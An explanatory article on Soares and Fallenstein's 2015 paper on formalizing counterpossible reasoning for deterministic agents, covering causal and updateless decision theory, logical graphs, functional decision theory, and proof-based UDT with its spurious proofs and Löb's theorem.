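# Soares and Fallenstein's "Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings"

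## The question the paper asks and the longer report behind it

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* is a ten-page paper in decision theory, the study of what makes one choice better than another. Its authors, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studies how to align advanced AI systems with human interests. The paper appeared in the proceedings of AGI-15, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Berlin in July 2015. The paper condenses part of a longer report by Soares and Fallenstein, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014).

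Suppose a deterministic program, such as an algorithm running inside a simulation, has to choose between several actions in a deterministic world. Its code and inputs determine which action it will select. To call that action the best, someone has to compare it with the others by considering what would happen if the program selected one of them instead. But the program can't select any of the others given its code and inputs, which raises the question of what "would happen" means here. Soares and Fallenstein admit that the question looks ill-defined at first glance, but they hold that every decision procedure that is part of its environment faces it.

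Soares and Fallenstein want a definition in the form of a precise process that takes a description of a problem and identifies the best available decision, relative to some set of preferences. For simplicity, they assume the preferences can be expressed by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. They say nobody could run such a process, but defining it would show that someone had fully understood the question. Without that understanding, they argue, it is hard to justify much confidence in any practical rule of thumb for deciding well. The two attempts may therefore require unlimited computing power, but picking the wrong action in even a toy example counts as failure.

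### Causal decision theory and a game against a copy

The standard academic answer to the question is causal decision theory (CDT), which rates an action by what it would cause and holds everything else fixed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized this with causal graphs. The graph represents the environment, with a node for each variable, including the agent's action, and arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an action *a*, the agent cuts the arrows that lead into the action node, sets the node to *a*, and follows the effects along the outgoing arrows to its utility. Pearl calls this an intervention. Because the incoming arrows are gone, nothing upstream of the action changes. The agent repeats this for every action and chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

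The first of Soares and Fallenstein's two complaints is that nobody has said how to draw the graph. An accurate physical description of an agent contains transistors or neurons, and no single item in it is "the action". There is often a sensible place to draw the boundary, but it becomes hard to find when, say, the agent spreads itself over several machines. In the 2014 report they add the case of an agent that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. A graph that leaves out the transistors may be unable to represent that side effect.

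Their other complaint is that CDT agents do badly in a whole class of problems where they could do well. The example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that two identical deterministic programs play once, without communicating, each knowing that the other is identical. The agent's payoffs are these:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

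Neither program's action causes the other's, so the causal graph has two action nodes with no arrow between them, each with an arrow to the agent's utility. Intervening on the agent's action therefore doesn't change the probability *p* that the opponent cooperates. The expected utility of cooperating is 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p*, and that of defecting is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of *p*, so a CDT agent defects. Its copy does too, so each gets 1, though each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

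(A later passage in the paper, written as the inner monologue of a causal reasoner, introduces *p* as the probability that the opponent *defects* and then gives the same totals. This is a slip, and the 2014 report has it too. Read that way, the totals should be 2 − 2*p* and 3 − 2*p*. The gap is still one unit, so nothing in the argument changes.)

Many decision theorists think defecting is not a mistake. David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, compared the game to an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor has foreseen that the agent will take it alone, and otherwise nothing. Lewis argued that in a Prisoner's Dilemma between similar people, each prisoner's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. He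 thought it rational to take both boxes, and rational to defect, however alike the prisoners are and however certain they are of deciding alike. One prisoner's choice doesn't affect the other's, and defecting leaves a prisoner better off whatever the other does. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperating with a psychological twin is auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is good evidence that the twin cooperates but doesn't cause the twin to cooperate. To the objection that people who take one box end up richer, causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. They can grant that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand and still hold that taking one box is irrational.

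The other side starts from the fact that the two actions must match. Only two of the four cells in the table can occur, and the one worth 2 is clearly better than the one worth 1. Soares and Fallenstein take this side and hold that "it is better to cooperate with yourself than defect against yourself". In the 2014 report they more bluntly called CDT's verdict incorrect. They explain the error by noting that the actions are logically connected, though causally separate. The totals 2*p* and 2*p* + 1 are averages over cells that include the impossible ones.

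Calculation can't settle this, because the camps disagree about which facts to hold fixed while the action varies. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for the 2020 PhilPapers survey report that, of 1,071 philosophers who answered on Newcomb's problem, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one. Among 48 decision theorists, a breakdown in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* shows 73% for two boxes and 21% for one. The paper therefore starts from a minority position among decision theorists. Its question also arises for a reader who sides with Lewis, because a causal reasoner also sets the output of a deterministic program to something that the program will not output, and then asks what follows.

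The dispute also arises when the prediction is imperfect. Lewis calculated that the evidence favours one choice and dominance the other when the prediction's reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the small prize divided by that of the large one. With prizes of a thousand and a million dollars, the threshold is 50.05%, barely better than chance. In the paper's game, defecting is worth 1 to a player and the opponent's cooperation is worth 2, so *r* is one half and the threshold is 75%. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers do whatever they predict the agent will do, agents that cooperate get an average payoff of 1.8 and agents that defect get 1.2.

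The rival argument, which favours cooperation, starts from the fact that identical algorithms produce identical outputs. The agent should therefore compare the possible logical outputs of its decision algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs, rather than the physical outputs of one piece of hardware. If the algorithm outputs "cooperate", both players cooperate and the agent gets 2. If it outputs "defect", both defect and the agent gets 1. The agent therefore cooperates purely out of self-interest, since the comparison ignores the opponent's payoff. This is one of the main ideas behind updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on the forum Less Wrong. The paper credits the idea to Dai and, independently, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, while the 2014 report lists Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn as the independent discoverers.

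### Counterpossibles

A UDT agent has to work out what would follow if its algorithm output "defect", when in fact the algorithm outputs "cooperate". For a deterministic algorithm with a fixed input, that supposition contradicts a mathematical fact, as does supposing that 7 × 8 is 54. Soares and Fallenstein use *counterpossible* to mean a counterfactual (a "what if" statement) whose condition is logically impossible. Philosophers use the word more broadly. In his survey of the debate, *Counterpossibles*, Alexander Kocurek includes any counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause, whether the impossibility is logical, mathematical, conceptual or metaphysical ("If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist").

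Kocurek reports an example from the philosopher David Vander Laan that is close to the paper's subject. A student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic, a standard formal theory of the natural numbers, and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The sentence "If this program were to print 'Contradiction!', Peano Arithmetic would be consistent" sounds false. Yet a computer could print the word through some fault, and then nothing would follow about arithmetic. People who reject the sentence are supposing that the code prints the word while working properly. UDT calls for the same kind of supposition about the agent's own code.

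Some counterpossibles seem to make good sense. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the hypothesis that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. We can easily imagine how the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail if P = NP, and this reasoning would seem just as valid after a proof that P ≠ NP. But in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so once P = NP is refutable, both "if P = NP, then Internet cryptography fails" and "if P = NP, then Internet cryptography is safe" are provable.

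The orthodox theory of counterfactuals reaches a similar result from what counterfactuals mean, rather than from what can be proved. In the accounts of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the closest possible worlds where its antecedent holds. If there are no such worlds, the counterfactual is trivially true, just as it is true that all the zebras in Kocurek's office are wearing pants, because there are no zebras in it. Lewis commented that one may react to an impossible antecedent with a shrug and say that, if it were so, "anything you like would be true!" In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Timothy Williamson shows that the result follows from a weak assumption, that the truth of "if A were so, B would be so" depends only on which worlds are A-worlds and which of those are also B-worlds. If A is impossible, there are no A-worlds,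 so every counterfactual with A as its antecedent has the same truth value. Since "if A were so, A would be so" should be true, all of them are true.

Opponents answer with examples. One is the claim that sick children in South America would have cared if the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had squared the circle in secret. This looks plainly false, although squaring the circle is impossible. Williamson attributes this reaction to people treating "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B" as incompatible, a rule of thumb that works well unless A is impossible. Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, defend what they call the common-sense view, that some counterpossibles are true and some false. Kocurek reports that critics of Williamson's account point to the pair "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would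 not be raining". People don't find these incompatible, though the rule predicts that they should. Williamson replies that better sense sometimes overrides the rule, which, Kocurek remarks, makes it hard to see what could count against the account.

If every counterpossible is true, then "if the agent did this, it would get the best outcome" is true of each action that the agent will not take, and a decision procedure cannot use such statements to rank the actions. Rejecting the orthodox view does not produce a ranking either. The usual alternative adds impossible worlds to the possible ones, but it then needs an account of which impossible worlds are closest to the actual one, and Kocurek finds that proposals for this have had "varying success". Soares and Fallenstein do not strictly need to refute Williamson. They could accept his account of the English word "would" and look for some other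 relation between actions and outcomes to use in choosing. They report that, to their knowledge, there was not yet a formal method of evaluating counterpossibles that was suitable for decision theory.

### What the 2014 report adds

The report came out in December 2014. MIRI announced it in *New report* (2014) as the second of six reports on the institute's research agenda. In *Two papers accepted to AGI-15* (2015), MIRI described the conference paper as a compressed version of some of the report's material. In a later version, the report is described as an extended version of the paper.

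The report and the paper justify the subject differently. Soares and Fallenstein begin the report with AI systems more intelligent than people, whose poor decisions at a critical moment could be catastrophic, and argue that good behaviour in tests is not enough reason to trust such systems. The paper mentions generally intelligent agents in its abstract, then goes straight to the question about the deterministic program.

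The report also discusses a theory that the paper does not, evidential decision theory (EDT), which rates an action by the expected outcome given that the agent takes it. This fails for a deterministic agent, because under an accurate enough description of the world, an action that the agent will not take has probability zero, and conditional probabilities given an event of probability zero are undefined. A little uncertainty removes that problem but creates another. An agent might be almost sure to take a poor action, and take the best one only if cosmic rays disturbed its circuits. Conditional on taking the best action, it has been hit by cosmic rays and would give up a good deal to be reset, so EDT may rate the best action below the poor one.

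The report also describes a case of blackmail. An AI agent that trades stocks assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real, and who can predict the agent perfectly, sends it a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. By the report's figures, such an agent can expect to lose about $100.2 million (a 99.6% chance of paying the researcher and a 0.4% chance of the scandal), compared with $0.6 million for an agent that refuses. A CDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

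A different blackmailer exploits CDT agents. It has a virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and it deploys the virus only when confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is deployed, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a CDT agent pays. The blackmailer can predict this, so it deploys the virus.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent would repair this weakness in itself only in part. If it is about to be copied and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy, it will rewrite itself to cooperate, because doing so causes both players to cooperate and raises its payoff from 1 to 2. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it won't, because the copy is by then causally separate. In general, a CDT agent that rewrites itself becomes one that handles problems well if they begin after the rewrite but badly if they began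 before it. A commenter on *can you control the past* calls this successor "Son-of-CDT" and makes the same complaint.

The *retro blackmail* case exploits the gap. The threat is the same, with $150 million at risk on each side and a demand for $100 million, but the researcher now works from the agent's *original* source code. The agent knows this, and it can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. It ought to rewrite itself to refuse payment, because the researcher would foresee this from the original code and would not release the virus. A CDT agent does not do this, because it treats the instance of itself that the researcher studies as a separate thing, whose choices its own rewriting cannot affect. It reasons that if that instance would pay, the virus will be released anyway, and an agent bound to refuse would lose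 $150 million while an agent free to pay would lose $100 million. Depending on how one draws the causal graph, a CDT agent might even spend $49 million to stop anyone from making it refuse.

Causal decision theorists concede that one should prepare for Newcomb's problem by acquiring the right disposition. But a causal reasoner sees value in preparing only if doing so causes the prediction, and here the prediction is based on code older than any preparation. A defender of CDT can still say that the researcher, like Newcomb's predictor, punishes rational agents. That reply may preserve CDT as an account of rational acts, but it offers little help to someone deciding what program to write, which is the position Soares and Fallenstein have in mind.

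Soares and Fallenstein's remedy in the report combines two ideas. The first is *policy selection*, in which the agent chooses a complete rule for what to do upon each possible observation and then follows it, instead of observing first and then choosing the best action. Such an agent refuses the ordinary blackmailer even after seeing the virus, because a policy of refusing keeps the virus away. But CDT with policy selection still pays in the retro case, since it still treats the instance in the researcher's hands as independent. The second idea, which fixes this, is to vary the algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm occurs.

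The conference paper keeps only the idea about algorithms and the two attempts to make it exact, one by editing a graph and the other by searching for proofs. The agent compares actions in the paper, whereas it compares policies in the report. This makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players observe nothing before they move and a policy is simply an action. But it leaves the theory's name unexplained, because "updateless" refers to the agent choosing its policy before it updates on what it observes. The paper also replaces the report's term "logical counterfactuals" with "counterpossibles", although the older term remains among the keywords in the authors' copy.

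The paper also omits a short section of the report on what to do if the problem proves too hard, or if very capable AI arrives before anyone has solved it. In that section, Soares and Fallenstein consider an indirect approach in which the AI system itself works out which decision theory people would have wanted, given more time to think. They doubt that this would avoid the work, since people would first have to trust the system to make that decision well. Settling for CDT would also leave work to do, because someone would still have to specify which part of the world is the agent's action.

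## First attempt: changing the algorithm's node in a graph

Under UDT, an agent should vary the output of its algorithm everywhere the algorithm runs. Pearl's causal graphs provide a method for changing one variable and following the effects, so a natural way to make UDT precise is to apply that method to an expanded graph, which Soares and Fallenstein call a logical graph. It has a node for each algorithm as well as nodes for physical variables, and its arrows represent both logical and causal links.

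Given such a graph, the agent finds the node for its own algorithm, A(). For each available action, it sets that node to the action, updates everything downstream, and records the expected utility. It then returns the action with the highest expected utility. This procedure differs from the causal one only in which node the agent changes.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, the node A() has arrows to both the agent's action and the opponent's. Every setting of A() makes both players act the same way, so the procedure compares only the payoff of 2 when both cooperate with the payoff of 1 when both defect, and returns "cooperate".

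The opponent need not be an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein also consider one who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the graph they want for this case, the opponent's action has two parents: A() and a random variable X, which settles whether the opponent copies the agent or does the reverse. Changing A() does not affect X, so the 80% stays fixed. Soares and Fallenstein give no expected utilities for this case, but they follow from the payoffs in the paper's game:

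| Output of A() | Opponent copies (80%) | Opponent does the opposite (20%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |

If the opponent copies with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*. Cooperating is better only if *q* is above 75%, which is also the threshold that Lewis's formula gives for this game. Against an opponent who copies 70% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.4 and defecting is worth 1.6. A useful graph must therefore show both that the players are linked and how strongly.

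### Where the graph comes from

Nobody has said how to get such a graph from a physical description of the world. CDT already has this problem with the node for the agent's action. The problem is worse for UDT, because a procedure for building the graph has to distinguish the algorithm from the hardware and recognise it on every machine that runs it. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether such a procedure would still work if the opponent's program were written in a different programming language or its code were obfuscated.

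Suppose the opponent runs an obfuscated copy of the agent's algorithm, and the graph gives that copy a separate node with no logical arrow from A(). The procedure then gives the same answer as CDT, so the agent and its copy both defect and get 1 each instead of 2. The agent also does worse if the opponent always defects and the graph wrongly treats it as a copy. In that case the agent cooperates, expecting 2, and gets 0, when it could have had 1 by defecting.

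Comparing the programs' outputs would not solve this. The players in this game receive no input, so an agent that cooperates has the same output as a one-line program that only prints "cooperate". The best reply to the one-line program is to defect, for a payoff of 3. A graph that merged the two programs because their outputs match would lead the agent to cooperate and get 2. The test for "the same algorithm" has to be stricter than matching outputs, but loose enough that a program still counts as the same after translation into another language.

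Even a perfect detector of copies would not be enough, because the 80% opponent is not a copy. If the graph left out that opponent's link to A(), the agent would defect and get 1.4 on average instead of 1.6. If the graph treated a 70% opponent as a full copy, the agent would cooperate and also lose 0.2 on average. In a footnote to the 2014 report, Soares and Fallenstein say that something "vaguely similar" to finding all copies of an algorithm is possible in some restricted settings. They cite a 2014 paper by Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues about programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

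### How a change should spread

Even if someone produced a graph with a node for every algorithm, the agent would still need a rule for how changing the output of A() affects the other algorithms' outputs. An opponent whose code refers to A() is an easy case. Soares and Fallenstein see no clear rule for algorithms that correlate with A() without referring to it, or for other agents who act on an imperfect model of the agent.

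The agent might face an opponent that someone else wrote independently, but that weighs the same considerations and nearly always reaches the same decision. If changing A() affects only algorithms that refer to it, the opponent's action stays fixed and the agent defects. Both then get about 1, when they could have had about 2 by cooperating.

A rule that changed everything correlated with A() would fail in other cases. The usual example is the *smoking lesion*, a hypothetical in which smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them lung cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1 million. If the agent treats cancer as depending on its decision, it gives up smoking and loses $1,000 without reducing its risk of cancer.

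Statistics alone cannot show which rule is right. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) discuss the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper's observation that renaming the variables in Newcomb's problem turns it into the smoking lesion, with all the probabilities unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent's output to change the prediction in Newcomb's problem but not to change whether the agent gets cancer in the smoking lesion, so the two problems need different graphs even though the correlations are the same.

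It is also unclear how much of the agent's own algorithm should change. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), imagines a decision procedure that gives one answer to problem P and another to problem P′. If the agent supposes a different answer to P, should it keep the answer to P′ fixed? If the answer to P′ can change too, the agent may choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in the other.

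### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares built their theory, *functional decision theory* (FDT), on graphs of this kind. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would yield the best outcome. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. They would have liked an operation that takes any logical sentence and revises the agent's beliefs to fit a world where the sentence is true, but they did not know how to define one. Instead, they require someone to supply the graph. Given beliefs *P*, a graph *G* and observations *x*, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

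E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

Here *V* is utility, "do" is Pearl's intervention, and FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the node for the output of the agent's own decision procedure on those inputs.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, this node has arrows to the agent's act and to the prediction, and a separate chance node determines whether the prediction is accurate. The graph resembles the one for the 80% opponent. Setting the node to "one box" gives a 99% chance of $1 million, or $990,000 on average. Setting it to "two boxes" gives $1,000 for certain and a 1% chance of the million, or $11,000 on average, so the agent takes one box.

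The formula covers how to use a graph but not how to get one, so both of the 2015 paper's obstacles remain. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out subjunctive dependencies from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they are unsure whether Pearl's framework can accommodate a satisfactory solution. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) presented FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy* and also conceded that the theory needs a better account of counterpossibles.

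Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", although either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent only needs to answer a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's algorithm had a different output, and that people answer such questions fairly well.

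This is some reason for optimism, but the comparison with mathematicians is imperfect. Someone who reasons about an unsettled conjecture doesn't know which side is impossible, whereas Soares and Fallenstein want to know what would follow from an output that the program provably does not give. Even if people have workable rules of thumb for this, those rules don't give the exact definition the 2015 paper was looking for.

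MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, are less optimistic and say that FDT has an "epistemic problem". In principle, a CDT agent can learn what it needs from a randomised trial, by finding similar agents who face the same decision, assigning them actions at random and recording how they fare. But to test a logical link, an experimenter would have to change how a piece of source code compiles everywhere at once. We can often imagine the result, but MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how to discover it by observation and experiment.

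They suggest that a version of EDT would probably work as a substitute. This version conditions on the agent's decision rule without first updating on its observations, and it needs no logical graph. But if a deterministic agent knows which rule it follows, every other rule has probability zero, so the objection to EDT in the 2014 report applies again.

### Whether the agent has to suppose something impossible

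In the 2024 conference paper *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that the agent can usually avoid counterpossibles. He is a causal decision theorist but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. "My decision algorithm" can mean the particular function the agent actually runs, or whichever function it happens to run. The particular function could not have had a different output, but the agent could have run a different function. On the second reading, then, "if my algorithm had chosen one box" is an ordinary counterfactual about an agent with different dispositions. Kocurek thinks this reading is arguably enough to give FDT's answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and a third standard case. Schwarz had already asked why the agent should not simply suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A.

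Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar proposal in 2017 and thought it did not avoid the difficulty. The predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the output of the agent's actual function, *d*. If the agent imagines running another function, it must also imagine that everyone who predicts *d* predicts it as if it behaved like the replacement, which is again a counterpossible.

Whether they are right depends on how the predictor works. If she examines whichever agent turns up, she would have examined the replacement and predicted its choice, which involves nothing impossible. If she has only a stored copy of *d*, replacing the agent's function does not change her prediction.

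The Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, which Kocurek does not discuss, raises the same issue. If one player had run a different program, the other would probably have run it too, provided that one programmer installed the same software in both. But if two teams had independently written the same program, there would be no reason to expect this, and to get UDT's answer the agent would still have to suppose that the program itself has a different output.

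Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also treats the agent's way of deciding as something that could have been different. He adds an ordinary causal node for the decision theory an agent follows. In Newcomb's problem, this node has an arrow to the prediction, since a predictor might pick up on effects of the theory such as eye movements or neural activity. He then asks which theory a policymaker should promote in a population. Assuming accurate beliefs and a sufficiently good predictor, CDT does better than EDT only if switching the population from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, or a tenth of a percentage point for prizes of $1,000 and $1 million. This approach needs no logical arrows, but Sjölander considers only agents who act independently of one another,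 so it does not yet cover the game between copies.

Kocurek accepts that counterpossibles are unavoidable if the agent is certain that it would still be running the same function even if its algorithm had produced a different output. He calls this assumption Counterfactual Robustness. He thinks it rarely holds for people, because they don't know which function describes their decision-making. Possible exceptions are someone who has learned their function through years of therapy or brain scans, and a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that they are certain they would follow it whatever it recommended. The assumption is more reasonable for artificial agents, which may have access to their own source code.

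Soares and Fallenstein's problem is of this last kind, since the agent's program is part of the problem description. An agent that knows its code does not have to make the assumption. It could still think that it would have defected only if someone had programmed it differently. But Soares and Fallenstein ask which action is best for a given program, and what would have happened with another program does not obviously answer that.

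Kocurek also argues that the problem can be solved where it does arise, and lists several existing accounts of counterpossibles. Some of these extend causal models with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise, much like the nodes of a logical graph. Schwarz had objected that supposing a mathematical falsehood while staying certain of basic arithmetic would break the laws of probability. Kocurek replies that the agent may use words such as "not" and "and" in a non-standard way under the supposition. The theorist describing the agent's beliefs still uses those words in the standard way and keeps the probabilities coherent.

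Kocurek suggests that an agent can find out which counterpossibles are true by reinterpreting its terms so that the supposition is true, then checking what else is true under that interpretation. There are a great many interpretations, and the context determines which are reasonable, so he concedes that "in a sense" the problem lingers. For a UDT agent, choosing among them looks much like deciding where the logical arrows go. Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents could learn which graphs earn the most utility across a range of typical scenarios. This might produce good decisions, but it would not explain what makes a graph correct in a scenario unlike those in training.

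## Second attempt: searching for proofs about each action

The graph procedure lacked a rule for how changing the output of A() affects other algorithms. Soares and Fallenstein point out that such a rule would make the graph unnecessary, because one could apply it directly to the environment, which is itself a program, E(), that contains the agent and computes an outcome. Their second attempt, *proof-based UDT*, uses formal proof as the rule. To predict what would happen if the agent took action *a*, it searches for an outcome *o* such that Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that if A() outputs *a*, then E() outputs *o*.

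### The procedure

The procedure takes descriptions of the two programs, a finite set of actions, and a finite list of outcomes sorted from best to worst. It then works as follows:

1. Start with the best outcome on the list.
2. Go through the actions in order. For each action *a*, check whether PA proves "A() = *a* → E() = *o*", where *o* is the current outcome. If it does, return *a* and stop.
3. If no action passes, move to the next outcome and repeat step 2.
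4. If the outcomes run out, return the alphabetically first action.

The arrow is the "if … then" of ordinary logic, which is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. So every such sentence about an action the agent doesn't take is true, whatever outcome it mentions. The procedure can rank actions only to the extent that PA fails to prove these sentences.

The procedure has no step that locates the agent inside E(). If E() runs A() twice, or contains a copy of it in another programming language, any proof of "A() = *a* → E() = *o*" has to account for that. If PA proves that an obfuscated program always gives the same output as A(), the proof can use that fact. The procedure also doesn't treat a one-line program that only prints "cooperate" as a copy of the agent. PA proves from the code of E() that defecting against that program yields 3, and an agent running the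 procedure defects.

A computer can't always complete step 2. A program can go through all the proofs in PA one by one and stop when it finds the right one, but if there is no such proof, it runs forever and never reaches the next action. The procedure therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein consider this requirement forgivable in a definition.

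In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, the outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. An agent that runs the procedure makes three checks:

| Outcome | Action | What the code of E() implies | Does PA prove that the action yields the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cooperate | Both cooperate, so the agent gets 2 | No |
| 3 | Defect | Both defect, so the agent gets 1 | No |
| 2 | Cooperate | Both cooperate, so the agent gets 2 | Yes, so the procedure returns "cooperate" |

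The first "no" is correct only if PA does not prove "A() ≠ cooperate". PA proves that cooperating yields 2, so if it also proved that cooperating yields 3, it would follow that the agent does not cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein note this in a footnote and cite a technical report, Benson-Tilsen (2014), *UDT with known search order*, for why it causes no trouble here.

In the 2014 report, Soares and Fallenstein apply the same procedure to policies in the retro blackmail case, where the outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. Refusing leads to 0, because the instance of the agent that the researcher studies also refuses, so there is no blackmail. Paying leads to a worse outcome, because the researcher foresees the payment and releases the virus. The procedure therefore returns "refuse" at the first outcome, 0.

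### A program that always outputs Low

The procedure can also evaluate a program that makes its decisions in some other way. Soares and Fallenstein's example has three actions, High, Med and Low, for which E() returns 3, 2 and 1. The program A() always outputs Low, even though High is the best action available.

Suppose the procedure checks Med before High. PA proves that A() outputs Low, and therefore that A() ≠ Med. PA then proves "A() = Med → E() = 3" by the principle of explosion. The procedure is still checking the first outcome on its list, so it returns Med.

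This is a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid, but the proof works only because the program provably does not output Med. It does not use what E() would return for Med. If the procedure checks High first, it gives the right answer, but a spurious proof would also have supported that answer. For this program, the procedure returns whichever of High and Med comes first, even if E() gives no payoff for either. The same can happen with any program for which PA can prove that some action is not taken.

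### When the agent runs the procedure itself

The most important case for decision theory is when A() *is* the procedure, applied to E() and to its own code. Such a program exists because Kleene's second recursion theorem allows a program to use a description of itself. The procedure's output is then the agent's action, unlike in the case where A() always outputs Low regardless of what the procedure recommends.

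Suppose PA proved that this agent does not take some action *a*. PA would then also prove that *a* yields the best outcome on the list, so the search would stop at that outcome. The agent would take either *a* or an action it checked earlier. It can't take *a*, because PA would then have proved something false. If it takes another action *b*, PA has proved that *b* yields the best outcome, and since the agent does take *b*, it gets that outcome.

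So either the agent gets the best outcome on the list, or PA does not rule out any of its actions. In the second case there are no spurious proofs, and the agent gets the best outcome that PA can prove is attainable.

The 2014 report makes a stronger claim, that PA can't rule out any of the agent's policies. This is wrong, and a small program in Fallenstein (2015), *From halting oracles to modal logic*, is a counterexample. An agent gets 10 for its first action and 5 for its second, and it begins by checking whether PA proves that the first action yields 10. PA proves this from the environment's code. PA also proves that the check succeeds, and therefore that the agent takes the first action and not the second. This means there is a spurious proof that the second action yields 10, but it does no harm because the agent already gets 10.

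The conference paper has the correct either-or version. Fallenstein also gave it in a comment on a post by the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it: cousin_it (2017), *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. (The post now carries the date 2017 but was online by November 2014.)

### Why consistency is not enough

Soares and Fallenstein say that their argument follows from the consistency of PA, but it needs PA to be sound. If PA proves that the agent does not take *a*, and the agent takes *a*, then PA has proved a falsehood. That makes PA inconsistent only if PA also proves that the agent *does* take *a*. To prove this for any action after the first, PA would have to prove that the earlier checks failed, which means proving that certain sentences have no proof in PA. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so this would amount to PA proving its own consistency.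 By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't do that unless it is inconsistent.

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, made the same mistake about a related agent, and changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" after a reader pointed it out. In the comments, readers worked out what could go wrong with a theory that is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives such a theory, T.

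An agent that uses T in place of PA misses the best action in the game with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 if it checks Low, then Med, then High. It first looks for a proof that Low yields 3. T proves that every sentence has a proof in T, including "A() = Low → E() = 3", so T proves that this check succeeds and that the agent takes Low. The check actually fails, because T also proves that Low yields 1, and a proof that it yields 3 would make T inconsistent. The agent moves on to Med. Although T is consistent, it has proved the false statement that the agent takes Low, and from this it proves that Med yields 3. The agent therefore takes Med and gets 2.

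This doesn't threaten the paper's conclusion for anyone who accepts that PA proves only truths about numbers, as most mathematicians do.

### Löb's theorem and the choice between 5 and 10 dollars

An agent that searches in a different order can go wrong even with a sound theory. The standard example is the *5-and-10 problem*, in which an agent can take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own code and the environment's. For each action, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action yields. It then takes the action with the higher recorded payoff.

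The trouble comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. For any sentence φ, if PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ", then PA proves φ. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, the condition concerns what PA proves about its own proofs, which are encoded as numbers. People who trust PA believe "if φ is provable in PA, then φ" for every φ, but PA proves this only when it also proves φ.

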